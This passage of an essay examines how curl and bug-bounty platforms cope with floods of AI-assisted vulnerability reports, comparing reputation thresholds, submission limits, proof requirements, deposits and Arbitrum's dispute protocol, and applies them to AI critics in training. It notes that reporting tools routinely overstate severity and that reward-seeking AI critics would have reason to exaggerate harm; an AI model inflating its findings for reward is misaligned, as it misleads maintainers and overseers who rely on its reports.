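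In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all of them involved AI, and that 15–16% were genuine, at least as high a share as before AI. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better tools therefore probably explain more of the improvement than the end of payments does.

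Better reports meant more work. At two reports a week and 5% valid, the team would confirm a vulnerability about every ten weeks. By late May it was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). At 15% valid, that means about one confirmed vulnerability a week. Each genuine flaw took fewer checks to find, but the team had at least three and a half times as many reports to check, and it had to write a patch and a public advisory for every flaw it confirmed.

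In October the project published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release (Stenberg's newsletter, 16 October 2026), and soon afterwards it received about ten new reports a day for several days (newsletter, 24 October). From 26 October, it required reporters to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub, where volunteers could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, but calls the change a matter of survival.

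In November Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which reduced the number that qualified, but 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem.

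curl still pays nothing for reports, and they continue to flood in, though unevenly. In one week of November, the project received eight new reports and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November. By 5 December, 19 vulnerabilities were awaiting publication with the next release, and the team had postponed another 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic's scanner until after that release, according to his newsletter of that date.

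The typical bad report has changed from an invented flaw to a real but trivial one. Many recent reports describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A critic who calls such a flaw a vulnerability is making a spurious critique, because the flaw isn't material, even though every factual statement in the report may be true. Stenberg considers reports that understate a flaw basically unheard of.

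### Reputation, limits and proof

Some platforms admit only people with a track record. According to HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, certain programmes require a minimum number of reputation points, which researchers can earn by sending valid reports elsewhere. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a team closes a report as not applicable. Stenberg found this a mild threat to established researchers and no threat to newcomers, who can open another account. They can get around a ban the same way.

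A reputation threshold avoids that problem, because a new account starts with no reputation. But it also excludes a first-time reporter who has found something serious.

Bugcrowd, another platform, permanently bans accounts for mass-producing submissions and asks for proof of identity before considering reinstatement, which makes a ban harder to escape. It also reviews any account that sends ten invalid reports in a row. Somebody whose reports are valid 2% of the time has an 82% chance of getting all ten wrong. An honest researcher with a 15% success rate, about average for curl in April, has a 20% chance. A review is therefore reasonable, but an automatic ban would catch many honest people.

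A reader of Cohen's post pointed out that Sherlock, which runs security reviews of blockchain software, pays researchers only if they have at least two valid bugs and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Someone with two valid bugs would lose the payment for both by adding eight invalid reports. This seems better designed than a ban, because researchers risk losing money they have already earned, and a second account would need two valid bugs of its own to be paid.

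Limiting the number of submissions protects the team's time no matter who is reporting. In February Stenberg wanted a platform that could impose such limits, and curl has since limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time. But a strict limit causes delays when one reporter has many real findings. At one report a week, Anthropic's 45 reports would have taken until the following September.

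Requiring proof is a direct defence against invented reports. Code4rena's *Bounties* rules require runnable code that demonstrates the flaw. The Ethereum Foundation goes further for most targets in its bounty, requiring reporters to reproduce the fault on a small test network or in a standard test of Ethereum's state. It rejects proofs that start from impossible conditions, such as a network with no validators. That requirement also helps against trivial reports, because the reporter must show that the fault could occur in something like real use.

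Such proof used to be hard to produce, which discouraged speculative reports, but AI has made it easy. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that a working demonstration now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a demonstration that exercises the real software is still useful, because running the demonstration is easier than reasoning about the claim. Cohen's reader complained of AI-written Python simulations that were hard to follow or refute.

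### Who gets the deposit back

Cohen proposes that anyone submitting a report to a bug bounty should deposit about $100, which happens to equal the cost of two hours' checking in the earlier example. Ideally, the company would refund anyone who made an honest mistake. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl in 2025 but found it rather hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

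Several bug bounty platforms now require a deposit, mostly for blockchain software, where researchers are used to paying online. Their rules differ mainly in how they treat mistaken reports.

| Platform | Payment | When the reporter gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | 25 USDC (about $25) | If the report is valid, or the developers accept it but won't fix it |
| Cantina | Set by each programme | If the report is valid or an honest mistake |
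| HackenProof | Set by each programme | If the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid one |
| Ethereum Foundation | A small amount of ether, which the reporter destroys | Never |

The strength of the deterrent depends on the deposit's size relative to the reward. If reporters lose their deposit whenever a report fails, and writing one still costs $5, a report is worth sending only when its chance of acceptance exceeds the figure below.

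| Deposit | $1,000 reward | $50,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| $25 | 2.9% | 0.06% |
| $100 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 2% |

A $25 deposit is enough to deter a report with a 2% chance of earning a $1,000 reward, but it has almost no effect when the reward is $50,000. Code4rena's bounties normally accept only high and critical risks, which tend to earn larger rewards, so its demand for runnable code probably keeps out more weak reports than its deposit.

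Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* sets a gentler rule, under which researchers lose the deposit for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports and for exaggerated severity, but not for an ordinary mistake. Suppose the deposit is $100, and assessors catch 80% of spam but mistake 10% of rejected honest reports for it. A spammer with a 2% chance of acceptance loses about $78 per report on average. An honest researcher with a 10% chance loses $9, compared with $90 if every rejection cost the deposit.

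The assessors then have to judge how hard a critic tried, and critics can fake effort. In this example, spam becomes profitable again if the assessors recognise less than about 15% of it. AI-generated text is also no longer a useful sign of spam if curl is typical, because all of the hundreds of reports it received in the months before October involved AI. Cantina's penalty for exaggerated severity suits current reports much better.

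Duplicate reports need a rule too, because people running similar tools find the same flaws. HackenProof refunds the deposit on a duplicate, which seems right when the first report was private. Sherlock's *Platform rules* deny a refund for bugs that are publicly known or were reported in an earlier audit, since a careful researcher could have looked those up.

A deposit can also bias the judge. Cohen warns that a fraudulent company could advertise a bounty on worthless software, keep the fees and reject every report. Even an honest company saves money by rejecting a valid report. On Code4rena, the company that would pay the reward normally rules on the report, though the researcher can appeal to judges whom Code4rena chooses. Another of Cohen's readers suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The Ethereum Foundation's rule has a similar effect because the ether is destroyed, so the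 Foundation gains no fee by rejecting a report, but researchers who are right also have to pay.

There is little evidence about how well any of this works. Sherlock advertises on its *Bug bounties* page that deposits discourage spam but gives no figures, and the other platforms' rules contain none either. The Ethereum Foundation warns on its submission form that a large increase in reports has slowed its replies. This shows that a small charge doesn't prevent such an increase, though there might have been more reports without it. Deposits would also do little for curl's present difficulty, because a team that refunds the deposits on true reports still has to read all of those reports.

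### Letting a machine settle the dispute

Much larger deposits are practical in disputes where the final ruling is almost certain to be correct. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply than Ethereum can, relies on such disputes.

1. A participant runs a batch of transactions, posts the result on Ethereum and locks up a deposit.
2. Anyone who has run the same batch and got a different result has about a week to post it, with a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the first result becomes final.
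3. In a dispute, both sides state what the computer's memory contained partway through. If they agree at that point, the error must come later, and if they disagree, it must come earlier. They then divide the disputed part again.
4. When they have narrowed the dispute to a single instruction, a program on Ethereum carries out that instruction and sees which side was right.
5. The loser forfeits the deposit.

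Forty rounds of halving narrow a dispute over a trillion instructions to a single instruction, much as in the prime-counting game from the 2018 debate proposal. Obfuscated arguments can't arise here, because an honest challenger has run the whole program and knows what the memory should contain at every point, so it can always say which half contains the error.

Somebody might also challenge a correct result just to delay withdrawals to Ethereum, which have to wait until the result is final. Each side has a limited total time for its moves, as with a chess clock, so one challenge can't go on indefinitely. The deposit is then the price of the delay, so if holding up withdrawals for a week is worth $50,000 to an attacker, the deposit has to be larger than that. Part of it should also go to someone other than the winner, because otherwise an attacker could play both sides using two accounts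 and get the whole deposit back.

Under Arbitrum's original protocol, an attacker with ten deposits could start one dispute after another and cause about ten weeks of delay. In 2025 Arbitrum replaced it with BoLD, which runs the disputes in parallel and lets everyone who supports the correct result defend it together. This limits the total delay to about two weeks, however many deposits the attacker is willing to lose.

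These deposits would be hard to justify with a fallible judge. Suppose a challenger deposits $10,000 and earns $500 for exposing a false result. If a human judge wrongly rejected 10% of true challenges, an honest challenger would gain $450 and lose $1,000 on average, so they would stay away. With a reliable machine, the same challenger expects to earn the full $500. Challengers can't pressure the machine either, so a false challenge can only cause delay.

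The machine can confirm only that the computer followed its program. If the program itself has a fault that lets somebody steal money, both sides will get the same result and have nothing to dispute. Finding that kind of fault still takes a bug bounty, with people deciding whether each report matters.

### Who a deposit keeps out

A $100 deposit is trivial for a security company but a serious sum for many students. HackenProof lets its top 100 researchers ask for credit if they have an urgent finding but no funds, which helps people who have already earned bounties but not newcomers. Arbitrum's deposits are far more than most individuals can afford, although several people can pool their money for one.

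More generally, deposits can discourage researchers from sending true reports they are unsure about. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that some odd behaviour is a serious vulnerability. If the reward is $1,000, a failed report forfeits a $100 deposit, and writing the report takes $5 of time, the researcher loses $50 on average by sending it. But if checking the report costs the company $100, it should want to see the report whenever the flaw could cost it more than $2,000. The deposit makes the researcher weigh the chance of being right against the reward, while the company cares about the harm. The loser-pays rule in court can similarly deter a patient with an unclear injury from suing.

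Refunds for honest mistakes and higher rewards both reduce this loss. A platform could also give each verified person a few free reports a year and charge a deposit only after that. Spammers would soon use up their free reports, while a newcomer with one good finding would pay nothing.

A developer can give every AI critic in training the same number of points to stake, so a deposit won't exclude critics for lack of money, as it can with people. But a critic that is only 5% sure of a serious flaw will still keep quiet unless the reward grows with the harm the flaw could do. Critics would then have a reason to exaggerate the harm, as the people and tools that report bugs to the curl project already do without being paid.
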